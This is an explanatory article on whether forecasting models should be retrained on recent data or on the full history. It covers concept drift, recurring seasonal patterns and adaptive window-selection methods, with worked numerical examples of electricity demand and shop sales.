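# Retraining forecasting models on recent data or on the full history when patterns recur

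## What retraining means and how patterns change or return

A forecasting model is a formula that uses today's information to estimate a future quantity, such as next week's electricity demand or tomorrow's bread sales. Its parameters are numbers that an analyst estimates from past data. Retraining means estimating those numbers again as new data come in, and the analyst must decide which past data to use. Recent data describe present conditions, but they are few and may cover only part of the year. Older data are more plentiful, but some may describe conditions that no longer hold.

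Suppose an electricity supplier refits its demand model every Monday on the last 90 days of data. This works well through late summer and early autumn. When the first cold week arrives at the end of October, the data go back only to the beginning of August. No day in the data averaged below 12 °C, the point at which the supplier's customers begin to heat their homes, so the data contain no information about how heating affects demand.

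The resulting error can be large. In France, where many homes heat with electricity, each 1 °C drop in winter temperature adds about 2,400 megawatts (MW) to national demand, according to an estimate by the grid operator RTE cited in emlyon's *When the climate upends France's electricity model*. A supplier serving a representative twentieth of that demand would need about 120 MW more for each degree. At 4 °C, eight degrees below the point where heating starts, a forecast that ignored heating would be about 960 MW too low.

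Forecasting is harder when the history contains no similar conditions, as grid operators in North America found when Winter Storm Elliott struck just before Christmas 2022. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, said its model "had never seen the conditions" of 23 December, when temperatures fell by a record amount at the start of a holiday weekend (S&P Global, 2023). MISO, its neighbour to the west, searched its December records and found no day close to the temperatures it expected. According to MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas*, peak-demand forecasts for 23 and 24 December were off by just under 10% on average. The official inquiry attributed the errors to poor weather forecasts and changed consumer behaviour as well as the missing history. The supplier is better placed than PJM was, because data from last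 winter exist and only its 90-day rule excludes them.

### Fitting, forecasting and refitting

A bare version of the supplier's model has two parameters, *a* and *b*:

forecast demand = *a* + *b* × *h*

Here *h* is how many degrees the day's average temperature is below 12 °C, or zero on warmer days. Fitting means choosing *a* and *b* to make the formula's errors on past data as small as possible, usually by minimising the sum of their squares. To forecast, the supplier keeps *a* and *b* fixed and calculates *h* from tomorrow's predicted temperature. To refit, it keeps the same formula and estimates *a* and *b* again from updated data.

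From August to October, *h* is zero every day, so *b* × *h* is also zero and every value of *b* fits the data equally well. Many fitting programs then return zero for *b*. The next refit after the cold week has only seven days out of ninety that help estimate *b*, so anything unusual about those days directly affects the estimate.

Each Monday the supplier refits the model from scratch, discarding the old parameter values and estimating new ones only from the data in the window. With a neural network, training can instead start from the existing values and adjust them using only the new data, which saves computing time. Earlier data then influence the forecast only through those starting values, and further training can overwrite what the earlier data contributed (catastrophic forgetting).

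### Four separate choices

A company that says it retrains weekly has specified how often it refits its model, but not which data it uses. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested the effect of frequency alone by refitting models of daily retail sales at intervals from 7 to 364 days, always on the whole available history. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, distinguish periodic retraining, which follows a schedule, from informed retraining, which waits for a signal from a change detector (an algorithm that watches for shifts in the data or the errors). Neither would have helped the supplier, because its data would still have contained no winter even if it had refitted every hour.

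Which patterns a model misses depends on how far back its training data reach. The training window is the stretch of past data on which an analyst fits a model. A sliding window has a fixed length, such as the supplier's 90 days, and drops the oldest day as each new day arrives. An expanding window, or full history, keeps all past data and grows as new data arrive. Zanotti reports that most practitioners use expanding windows, especially when their series are short. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) also uses one for its datasets with at least a year of test data. Each month, it trains new models on all earlier data but reserves the latest month, the one most like the present, for checking the models during development (validation).

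Whether the longer window helps depends on the series. In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) show two records of internet traffic, one that changes character halfway through and one that stays steady. They expect training on the full history to hurt in the changed series, because the past no longer resembles the present, and to make little difference in the steady one. Training on recent data alone also cut energy consumption by up to 25% in the 2025 work on energy use, which dealt with predicting computer failures.

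Fitting can minimise a weighted sum of squared errors, in which each past day counts in proportion to a weight. A sliding window gives every day inside it a weight of one and every day outside it a weight of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the alternative of keeping all the observations and giving the new ones more weight. If the weight shrinks by 1% with each day of age, a day from 90 days ago counts about 40% as much as today, and a day from a year ago about 3%. Last winter would still slightly affect the supplier's estimate of *b*.

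The data used to train a model is different from the recent history that the fitted model takes as input, though people often confuse the two. Zanotti's models, for example, take past sales (lags), rolling averages and calendar features such as the month and the day of the week as inputs. A model trained on ten years of data may need only the last seven days to produce a forecast. A model can also respond to recent events without being refitted. If the supplier adds yesterday's demand to the model's inputs, the forecast will rise after the first cold day because yesterday's demand was high, even though the parameters are unchanged. This correction comes a day late and is probably too small. Pretrained forecasting models rely heavily on this mechanism. They take in a long stretch of past data, called the context, and forecast from it with fixed parameters.

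### How relationships change

The usual name for change that puts a fitted model out of date is concept drift, but writers draw its boundary in different places. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use "concept" for the joint probability distribution of the inputs *X* and the outcome *Y*, and drift occurs between times *t* and *u* whenever

P<sub>t</sub>(*X*, *Y*) ≠ P<sub>u</sub>(*X*, *Y*).

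Concept drift can refer to two kinds of change. Many papers call it virtual drift when the inputs change but the relationship P(*Y* | *X*), the distribution of the outcome for given inputs, stays the same, and real drift when the relationship itself changes. For a decision about retraining, the narrower sense of concept drift, which covers only real drift, is the useful one, because real drift is the main reason old data becomes misleading.

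Khan and Sadaoui illustrate virtual drift with a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The supplier's situation is similar. At 4 °C its customers heat their homes as they did last year, and only the temperatures have moved outside the range of the training window, so last winter's data are still valid. If the supplier had left out temperature and predicted demand from the day of the week alone, the same cold week would look like real drift, because demand on a Tuesday is now far higher than it was in September. Whether a change counts as real drift therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of inputs.

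A regime is a period during which the relationship is roughly stable (machine-learning papers say "concept" here as well). Drift is sudden when one regime replaces another within a very short time, as in a stock market crash. It is gradual when the change takes longer, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) pointed out that this word had been covering two processes. In one of them the old and new regimes coexist for a while and the new one turns up more and more often. Webb and colleagues write this as a mixture,

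P<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *f*<sub>t</sub>) P<sub>old</sub> + *f*<sub>t</sub> P<sub>new</sub>,

with *f*<sub>t</sub> rising from 0 to 1, and give the example of engineers who switch between a faulty sensor and its replacement while they test the new one. In the other process, incremental drift, the relationship slides through intermediate states, as a town's demand does when households replace gas boilers with heat pumps street by street. The distinction matters for old data. During a mixture they still describe part of what is coming, whereas under incremental drift every past month is a little wrong, and older months are usually more so.

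Drift is recurring when an earlier regime returns. Webb and colleagues formally require the distance between the distributions of two separate stable periods to be zero. No two real winters match exactly, so in practice the condition has to mean something like "close enough that a model fitted in one period would forecast well in the other". Most of these terms were developed for classification, where the outcome is a category, but *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) applies the same types of drift to the prediction of numbers.

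### Three ways for a pattern to come back

*CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, counts the yearly cycle of seasons as recurrent drift. That is reasonable for a model with no calendar information, but for someone choosing a training window, it groups together situations that call for different data.

Some patterns repeat on fixed dates and keep their shape. For years, a bakery has sold twice as much bread on Saturdays as on Tuesdays. A model with the day of the week among its inputs represents this with one unchanging rule, so the relationship does not drift, and 90 days contain at least twelve Saturdays for estimating it. A calendar input can also represent the bakery's Christmas rush, which is just as regular. But a 90-day window that ends in November contains no Christmas from which to estimate the effect, so the input is as useless as *h* was in August.

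Other seasonal patterns return every year in an altered form. In a town where more households buy air conditioners each year, the July peak in electricity use gets somewhat higher every summer. The emlyon analysis finds evidence of this in two French regions that have warmed almost equally, by about 1.6 °C. Each extra degree on a hot day adds roughly 72 MW of demand in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes but only 26 MW in Grand Est, a gap that the analysis attributes to air conditioning. It forecasts that France's annual peak will move slowly from winter towards summer. In India, winter peaks are nearing the summer ones. Peak demand in December 2025 rose 7.5% from a year earlier to 241 gigawatts, close to the summer highs, according to Energy Connects' *India Winter Power Demand Nears Levels Seen in Scorching Summers*. Data from old summers and winters still helps predict when such peaks will come, but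 a model that treats that data as current will get their height wrong.

Some regimes return on no schedule. A café stands on the detour around a bridge, and its morning sales double whenever the city closes the bridge for repairs. The last closure was three years ago and lasted a month. Calendar inputs can't predict the next one. The data from that month are the most useful the café has for forecasting sales during another closure. A one-year sliding window no longer includes them, and in an expanding window three years of ordinary mornings outweigh them unless the model has an input that marks the closure.

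Real seasons fall between these cases. Webb and colleagues note that the yearly cycle has a fixed length, but when winter starts and how long it lasts vary within it. A model that used the month as an input would predict the supplier's heating demand to rise and fall on the same dates every year. Temperature shows when the cold actually comes, which is one reason to prefer it as an input.

### Testing forecasts in time order

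The standard way to compare two training windows fairly is rolling-origin evaluation, which reproduces the conditions in which the forecasts will be used. The analyst picks a date, called the forecast origin, fits the model only on data up to that date, forecasts the days that follow, and records the errors. The origin then moves forward, the training window slides or expands, and the process repeats until the test data run out. Testing on randomly selected days instead would let a model train on December to predict November. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the model forecasts. In Zanotti's tests on daily Walmart sales, the horizon was 28 days and the origin moved one day at a time through 364 days, with refits only as often as the schedule under test required.

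Zanotti chose a full year so the results would not depend on a particular season. The 90-day window would score very well if the supplier's model were tested only from June to September. Even a full year includes only one first cold week, the event that matters most here, so several years would be better where the data allow.

The errors then need a summary. If *y*<sub>i</sub> is the actual value, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> the forecast and *n* the number of forecasts, the two common measures are

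mean absolute error = (1/*n*) Σ |*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>|

mean squared error = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>)²

Squaring errors gives large misses much more weight, which can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model is wrong by 100 MW on nine days and by 960 MW on the tenth, while another is wrong by 190 MW every day. The mean absolute errors are 186 and 190 MW, so the first model is slightly better by that measure. The mean squared errors are 101,160 and 36,100, so the second is much better by that one. Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimises the expected squared error. This is why Zanotti avoided absolute errors for individual products. If an item sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, and a forecast of no sales would score well.

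An average error can hide the days on which old data would have mattered. Grid operators usually judge their forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by actual demand. The inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, reproduced in a Public Citizen filing, found that the error in PJM's daily peak forecast had exceeded its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former adviser to energy regulators, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Unusual weather does not always make forecasts worse, though. RTE's day-ahead forecasts for France are off by 523 MW on average on heatwave days, against 750 MW on ordinary days, so it helps to compute errors separately for the conditions in question before blaming the training window.

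## How much old data to use when the past becomes outdated

Last winter's data would help the electricity supplier because its customers still heat their homes as they did then. When behaviour has changed for good, old data pull the forecast towards conditions that no longer exist. But discarding them leaves the model with fewer observations, so it picks up more of their noise. A few lines of algebra give the size of both effects for the simplest forecast, an average of past values.

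### A single change

A kiosk forecasts tomorrow's sandwich sales as the average of its past daily sales, which vary around a mean with noise variance *s*². An office opened next door *m* days ago and raised the mean by *d* sandwiches a day. The kiosk also has *n* days of sales from before the opening. If it averages only the *m* recent days, the forecast misses the new mean only by chance, and the expected squared error is

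*s*²/*m*

If it averages all *m* + *n* days, the chance error falls to *s*²/(*m* + *n*). But the old days make up a fraction *n*/(*m* + *n*) of the data and are *d* too low on average, so the forecast is too low by *nd*/(*m* + *n*). The expected squared error becomes

*s*²/(*m* + *n*) + (*nd*/(*m* + *n*))²

Comparing the two expressions shows that keeping the old data lowers the error exactly when

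*d*² < *s*²(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

If the noise has a standard deviation of *s* = 10, and there are 20 days of data since the opening and 80 from before it, the threshold is a shift of 2.5 sandwiches a day. If the office added 2 a day, the expected squared error is 3.56 with the old data and 5 without them. If it added 4, the error is 11.24 with the old data and still 5 without them. Tomorrow's noise adds 100 to each of these figures, whichever window is used. In the kiosk's records, the first comparison would therefore be about 103.56 against 105, and detecting that difference would take a very long test.

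The right-hand side of the condition is the variance of the difference between the average after the opening and the average before it, so old data help when the true shift is smaller than one standard error of the measured shift. Analysts usually want about two standard errors before they call a change real. A shift of 4 is 1.6 standard errors here. A conventional test at the 5% level would miss it nearly two-thirds of the time, even though keeping the old data more than doubles the error.

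The threshold also falls as new data accumulate, from 4.6 sandwiches five days after the opening to 1.6 after 80 days. If the shift is 4 sandwiches, the kiosk should keep all its old data for the first six days and drop them on the seventh.

The kiosk could also keep just a few of the old days. Even when the shift is 4 and there are 20 days of new data, adding the last four days before the opening lowers the error from 5 to 4.61. Pesaran and Timmermann showed more generally, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), that when the coefficients of a linear regression change once, the best forecast often uses some data from before the break. The forecast should use more old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when the noise increased at the break. The kiosk's condition already includes the first two factors. If sales before the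 opening had been noisier, with a standard deviation of 20, the third factor would lower the threshold from 2.5 to about 1.6.

Their proof requires inputs that are independent of the noise at every date, which rules out a model that uses yesterday's sales to predict today's. For such models they ran simulations, with samples of 100 to 200 observations and 5,000 runs per experiment. One method they tested estimated the date and size of the break, then calculated how much old data to include. It generally did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, because the estimates were poor. In one experiment with a small break after observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16. In theory, some old data can help, but calculating how much to include depends on the date and size of the break, which forecasters rarely know well.

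Soon after a break, it may not be possible to use only new data, because tests find a break only after a long delay and accurate estimation needs at least two or three observations per parameter (Hännikäinen, 2016, *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*). Hännikäinen compared the full history with methods that favour recent data without trying to date the break. For US inflation after a break in the early 1980s, these methods' errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those of the full history. The full history also did well for US economic growth from late 2008 to early 2011, though by smaller margins. This evidence covers only the first few years after a break and only small autregressions, which predict a series from its own last value.

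### Gradual drift

Suppose now that the neighbourhood changes a little every day, and the kiosk's true mean takes a random step up or down with variance *q*. The kiosk averages the last *w* days. A step that came after the *k* oldest days in the window is missing from *k* of the *w* observations, so the average lacks a fraction *k*/*w* of that step. Adding up (*k*/*w*)²*q* for every step in the window gives about *qw*/3, and the total expected squared error is about

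*s*²/*w* + *qw*/3

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

*w* = √3 · *s*/√*q*

With *s* = 10 and steps that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best window is about 35 days.

| Window (days) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 35 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
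| 365 | 0.3 | 30.4 | 30.7 |

The window length does not have to be exact, because a window half or twice as long as the best one raises the error by only a quarter. The best length is inversely proportional to the typical step, so misjudging the speed of drift by a factor of two also raises the error by a quarter.

The direction of the steps matters more. Random steps partly cancel, but if the mean rises by 0.5 sandwiches every day, an average over *w* days lags behind by about *w*/4 sandwiches, and the best window is only about 9 days. If the trend continues, adding a trend term to the model would work better than using such a short window.

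### Estimation error and drift error

Both versions of the kiosk's problem have the same form. Estimation error comes from fitting on a limited number of noisy observations, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. Drift error comes from training on conditions unlike those being forecast, and in these examples it grows with the window. For models more complicated than an average, the two parts rarely have exact formulas, but they do have upper bounds. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, write the bound for a window of the latest *r* observations as

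error ≤ *C*/√*r* + *D*(*r*)

The first term has √*r* where the kiosk's had *w* because the errors here are not squared. The constant *C* is larger for more flexible families of models. *D*(*r*) measures how far the window's data differ from today's, by taking the largest gap in expected loss between the two for any model in the family.

If the data's distribution moves by at most Δ at each step, then *D*(*r*) is at most *r*Δ, and the best window is proportional to Δ<sup>−2/3</sup>. The best window for the kiosk's steady rise follows the same power law. For decades, methods of this kind required the user to supply Δ in advance. If the user guessed too high, the method used a short window even when the data had not drifted.

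Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not use Δ. It starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each step, it finds the model in the family whose average loss differs most between the *r* observations in the window and the latest 2*r*. If that difference is at most four times a bound on what noise could produce, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops, and the forecaster fits the model on the latest *r* observations.

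This works because doubling the window reduces the estimation error by a known amount and adds drift error no greater than the difference between the two windows. A forecaster can estimate that difference because both windows contain many observations, but cannot estimate how far a window is from today's distribution with only one observation from today.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best achievable value of

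*C*/√*r* + (largest distance between today's distribution and any distribution in the window)

apart from a small extra term for having tried several windows. When nothing has drifted, the algorithm uses at least half the record and does almost as well as if it had known. For two-way classification, they also show that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

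The proof assumes that observations are independent, which daily sales or temperatures seldom are. It also assumes that estimation error shrinks at a known rate, because the algorithm uses the constants in that rate to set its threshold. The algorithm must also compute the largest gap between the windows. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for linear regression and some classifiers, but the exact calculation is too hard for many families of models. An approximation that may be off by a factor of α weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to about α².

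The "constant factor" in the guarantee also matters. Suppose the kiosk has 100 days of sales with normally distributed noise, and the office opened 20 days ago. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the proof needs a threshold so high that the algorithm would typically use 64 days of data unless the office added about 180 sandwiches a day, 18 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the office added 4 sandwiches a day, the algorithm would almost always use 64 days, with a mean squared error of 9.1, compared with 5 for the last 20 days alone. The theorem describes how the error scales as data and drift change, but a practical version of the algorithm needs a lower threshold.

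### Related rules and their tests

In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) reject a window of recent data if a model fitted on it does clearly worse than a shorter window's model on the shorter window's data. They then use the longest remaining window, a rule they call "expansion until proven guilty". In one test, they used emergency visits in New York City to plan hospital nurse numbers. Using data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as using only the previous week, and their rule cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with alternatives. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) similarly uses the largest window in which any shift in the data is negligible.

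The same reasoning helps in choosing between models that are already fitted. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) estimates how much better one model currently is than another by averaging the difference in their past losses. To decide how far back to average, it compares each window's result with the result from every shorter window and estimates the drift error as the disagreement beyond what noise could explain. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift error and noise.

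Tests of the adaptive rule used two records that favour opposite choices. The share of machine-learning papers that deal with deep learning drifted slowly over 200 weeks. Choosing models by their last 64 weeks of performance gave the lowest error there, 1.7 thousandths, against 4.5 for the last four weeks and 2.4 for the adaptive rule. Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly over 16 years, and a four-month window worked best, with a mean squared error of 0.069, against 0.091 for 64 months and 0.071 for the adaptive rule. The rule came fairly close to the best fixed window in both cases without advance information about which kind of record it was applied to. A fixed window of 16 periods did as well as the rule on both records, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

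All these rules treat a difference between new and old data as drift, but the difference can also arise because the new records are incomplete. Suppose 10% of each month's customers eventually return what they bought, but only 4% of the newest customers have done so yet. The return rate then appears to have fallen. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) shows that comparison rules of the kind Han and colleagues and Huang and Wang build on can then keep only the newest group, whose records are the least complete. More data make this mistake more certain, because they make the false difference clearer. Dividing each group's rate by the fraction of returns that should have arrived by its age corrects the problem. The choice of window then again depends on balancing drift against noise.

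### Why flexible models need longer windows

A model with more parameters has more to estimate from the same data. In a linear regression with *p* parameters, the estimation error is roughly *ps*²/*w*. If the drift error stays at *qw*/3, the best window is √*p* times as long, so the kiosk's 35 days would become about 104 for a model with nine parameters. But a richer model may capture patterns that a simple one misses, and any comparison of the two has to include that benefit.

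Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, which they revised in August 2026, bound all three effects together. For a model fitted on the last *k* periods, the error beyond that of the best possible forecast is, up to constants, at most

misspecification + estimation error + largest distance between today and any period in the window

Misspecification is the error that would remain if the chosen type of model had unlimited data from today's conditions. A more flexible model reduces it but increases the estimation error. A longer window lowers the estimation error again, but it may include a period very different from today. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under two distributions.

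In the paper's worked example, the outcome follows a straight line plus a small wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η each period. A linear model can't fit the wave, and its best training window is proportional to η<sup>−1/2</sup>. A flexible model can fit the wave, and its best window is proportional to η<sup>−3/5</sup>. With η = 0.0001, and leaving out constants, the best window is about 100 periods for the linear model and 250 for the flexible one. In this case, the flexible model is worth using only if γ is above roughly 0.16. If the slope changes faster, the wave has to be larger still. A forecaster who chooses the model first and then the window, or the reverse, can therefore miss the best combination.

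Capponi and colleagues tested the idea on the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios. They compared a linear model trained on the latest 64 months with a random forest (a flexible model that averages many decision trees) trained on all the data since 1987. In each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, the linear model did better in more than half of the industries. In some calmer years, including 1994 and 1996, a random forest trained on 64 months also beat the one trained on the full history in at least half of the industries.

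They then built a method that chooses the model and its training window together. Each month it starts with many candidates, including random forests and several kinds of linear model, trained on windows from one month to the full history. It compares the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament, using a version of Han and colleagues' rule to decide how far back to compare each pair's results. The fixed-window alternatives use the same candidates but always compare them over the same length of past performance. The table gives the out-of-sample *R*², the share by which each method reduced squared error compared with always forecasting a return of zero.

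| Past performance used to choose a model | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Full history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

Over the whole period, the adaptive method's *R*² was 14% higher than that of the best fixed window, which was the full history. The absolute gain was 0.006, which is small but useful because returns are very hard to predict. A portfolio built on its forecasts had a monthly Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.33, compared with 0.30 using the full history.

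The adaptive method's clearest win in a recession came in 1990, but the data begin in September 1987, so the 32-month window and the full history then differed by at most five months, including the stock market crash of October 1987. The gap between 0.009 and −0.031 is therefore mostly evidence about whether to include the crash and its aftermath, and it comes from a test that lasted five months. In the other two recessions, the adaptive method beat the best fixed window by only 0.002.

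The shortest of the four windows did worst in both of the later recessions. Capponi and colleagues suggest that returns in a crisis are so volatile that comparing models takes more data. They also point out that a long window may contain earlier crises, which can resemble the current one more closely than the months just before it do.

### When age is a poor guide to relevance

That second explanation does not fit the usual picture of drift, in which data become less relevant as they age. The windows in all these methods end today and run back without a gap, so a forecaster cannot include an old crisis without also including the calm years since. The bounds have the same limitation because they depend on the largest distance between today and any period in the window, which can only stay the same or grow as the window gets longer. If the supplier applied such a rule in January, the window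 would have to include the previous summer before it could reach the previous winter. The guarantee would still hold, but only in comparison with other unbroken windows.

A long history is safe to use when conditions alternate rapidly but only slightly. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the correct classification of a few cases flips at every step. Every past step is still close to the present one, so their algorithm can use a long window. Choosing how much old data to use is harder when conditions change a lot and later return. Pesaran and Timmermann noted that after several breaks, early data can be more useful than recent data if the parameters have returned to their earlier values.

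The same problem affects the choice between models. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, scored candidate models on many past periods and varied how much each period counted. In US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed only once, from sex to education in 1983, and scores that weighted all periods equally were slow to reflect the change. In flight-delay data, the best predictor changed with the seasons, and equal weights worked best once each month had at least 250 flights. Baranovski concludes that recent periods should count more when conditions keep moving further from those of the past, but that when conditions recur, the right weights depend on the path those conditions follow.

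A forecaster often knows part of that path, such as when the next winter will come. Han and colleagues say their method does not use regularities such as seasonality and trends, and they call for methods that detect these patterns and use older data.

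## What a recent-only window loses when seasons return

Knowing when winter will come helps a forecaster only if the training data include a winter. Suppose a shop's mean daily demand follows a sine wave over the year, from 20 units above its annual average in mid-July to 20 below it in mid-January. Actual demand varies around each day's mean with a standard deviation of 10 units. The shop ignores the calendar and forecasts tomorrow's demand as the average over the last *w* days.

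### How the error rises and falls with window length

Noise contributes 100/*w* to the expected squared error, as it did for the kiosk. The season adds a second part, because a trailing average lags behind the wave and flattens it. Averaged over every date in the year, this part is

200 × (1 + *D*² − 2*D* cos φ)

The 200 is the variance of the wave, which is half its squared height. The angle φ = π(*w* + 1)/365 is the average age of the data, expressed as an angle in the yearly cycle. Averaging over *w* days multiplies the wave's height by *D* = sin(π*w*/365) / (*w* sin(π/365)), which is almost 1 for a week of data and exactly 0 for a year. Tomorrow's noise would again add 100 to every total.

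| Window (days) | Error from noise | Error from season | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 107.1 | 108.2 |
| 182 | 0.5 | 282.6 | 283.2 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 318.5 | 318.9 |
| 365 | 0.3 | 200.0 | 200.3 |
| 450 | 0.2 | 155.0 | 155.2 |
| 620 | 0.2 | 240.6 | 240.8 |

The best window is about 15 days, and around that length the trade-off looks like the kiosk's. As the window grows further, the error rises to a peak at about eight months, falls until the window is nearly 15 months long, rises again, and eventually settles near 200. An analyst who tried only 182, 365 and 450 days would see the error fall with each longer window and might conclude that more data always help.

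Averaging the last six months gives worse forecasts than averaging the last twelve because, in spring and autumn, the shorter window covers only the low or high season. In mid-July, the last six months run from the seasonal low to the seasonal high, so they average out to the annual mean, as the last twelve do, and both forecasts are 20 too low. In mid-October, demand is passing through its annual mean on the way down. The full-year average is then right apart from noise, but the last six months include only the high season, so their average is 12.7 too high. In mid-April it is 12.7 too low. These extra misses add about 81 to the full year's 200 in mean squared error, and forecasting a day ahead adds most of the rest.

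The 450-day window does better than the full-year window for a related reason. Seasonal effects cancel out over its latest 365 days, but the other 85 days come from the months leading up to the same date last year, so they pull the average weakly towards the current season.

The bounds behind the adaptive rules, such as the one Han and colleagues use, don't account for this cancelling. In mid-October they include a drift of 20 for a full-year window, even though the window's average is right.

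Real forecasts show a similar pattern. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) combined temperature forecasts from several weather models, weighting each model by its past errors, and varied how many days of past errors counted. The combined forecast improved sharply with windows of about 360 days, which include the same season a year earlier. It became slightly worse near 300 and 600 days, where other seasons made up more of the window. Unlike the shop's error, the combined forecast's error generally fell as the window grew from its minimum of 60 days, probably because the relative skill of weather models changes less over the year than the shop's demand does.

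### Averaging the same season in earlier years

The shop could instead average the 15 days around tomorrow's date in each of the last three years. That gives 45 observations, so noise contributes only 100/45, or about 2.2. The seasonal wave is almost the same height on all of those days, so the season adds almost nothing.

The risk is that this year differs from earlier ones. Suppose each whole year runs above or below the wave by a random shift with variance *v*. The last 15 days already include this year's shift, but the earlier years do not. This year's shift therefore adds *v* to the error, and the average of the three earlier shifts adds *v*/3:

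expected squared error = 2.2 + (4/3)*v*

This is below the 10.4 of the best trailing average if the standard deviation of the shifts is less than about 2.5. If demand grows steadily, the shop must also correct for growth, because the data from the three earlier years is two years old on average. Uncorrected growth of 5 units a year would make the forecast 10 units too low and add 100 to the squared error.

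Earlier years become more useful relative to recent data as the forecast horizon grows. Recent data become less relevant the further away the forecast date is, while last January's data are equally useful for a January forecast made in December or in September. The table gives the best trailing average for each horizon and the size of shift below which the same-season average beats it.

| Forecast horizon | Best trailing window | Its error | Earlier years win if shifts have a standard deviation below |
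|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 days | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 days | 12 days | 17.5 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | 7 days | 77 | 7.5 |

Three months ahead, no trailing average of any length does noticeably better than the annual mean, with its error of 200.

Weather services face the same choice when they correct systematic errors in their forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) describes sliding windows as still common for one standard correction method because they adapt quickly to the seasons, though they must be long enough for stable estimates. The method's inventors found that 30 to 45 days worked best for temperature. In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) used temperature forecasts for weather stations in central Europe to compare a window of the last 40 days with one that also included 81 days around the same date in every earlier year available.

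Data from earlier years improved the forecasts at stations in the plains, foothills and mountains. The older data usually helped even after the European weather centre changed its forecasting system, which made the earlier errors less representative. Lang and colleagues conclude that steadier estimates mattered more than quick adaptation. Their corrections start from a physical forecast that already includes most of the seasonal pattern, so a shift from year to year probably harms their forecasts less than it would harm the shop's.

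### Keeping the season without keeping all the data

Same-season averaging needs the old records for every forecast, but a model can store the seasonal pattern in its parameters. The simplest way is to add a calendar input, such as a separate level for each month. With three full years of data and no yearly shifts, twelve monthly levels would give the shop an expected squared error of about 5.7. Only 1.1 of that is noise, and the rest arises because demand changes within each month while the monthly level stays fixed.

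A sine and a cosine term follow the season more smoothly:

mean demand = *a* + *b* sin(2π*t*/365) + *c* cos(2π*t*/365)

Here *t* is the day of the year, and *b* and *c* together set the height of the wave and the date of its peak. With only three parameters to estimate, the expected squared error falls to about 0.3. The example favors this model because the shop's demand really is a sine wave. A season with a flat summer and a steep autumn would need more pairs of terms with shorter periods, each adding two parameters, but still far fewer parameters than a separate level for every day of the year. A seasonal pattern usually takes one parameter fewer than the number of seasons, or 364 for daily data. R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* recommends sine and cosine terms when that number is large relative to the sample.

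The effect of an input can also vary with the season. For the electricity supplier, a one-degree drop in temperature might add more demand in January than in October. *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework* (2019) presents a model, fitted to several years of data at once, in which each coefficient is a constant plus a smooth function of the day of the year. The extra flexibility may be unnecessary if the inputs already explain the seasonal differences.

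All these models still need the old data at the next refit. Seasonal exponential smoothing, also called the Holt-Winters method, does not. It stores a level, a trend and one number for each season, called a seasonal index, and adjusts them after every observation. *The Legacy of Holt-Winters* (2010) credits the method's popularity with companies partly to how little data it has to store. In the form that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Holt-Winters*, give, the update for one index is

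new index = (1 − γ) × old index + γ × (*y* − *L*)

The old index is the one from the same season in the previous cycle, *y* is the new observation, and *L* is the forecast from the level and trend alone. The smoothing parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. If the shop's January index is −20, γ is 0.2 and demand this January is only 12 below *L*, the index becomes −18.4. Equivalently, the rule adds γ times the latest forecast error to the old index.

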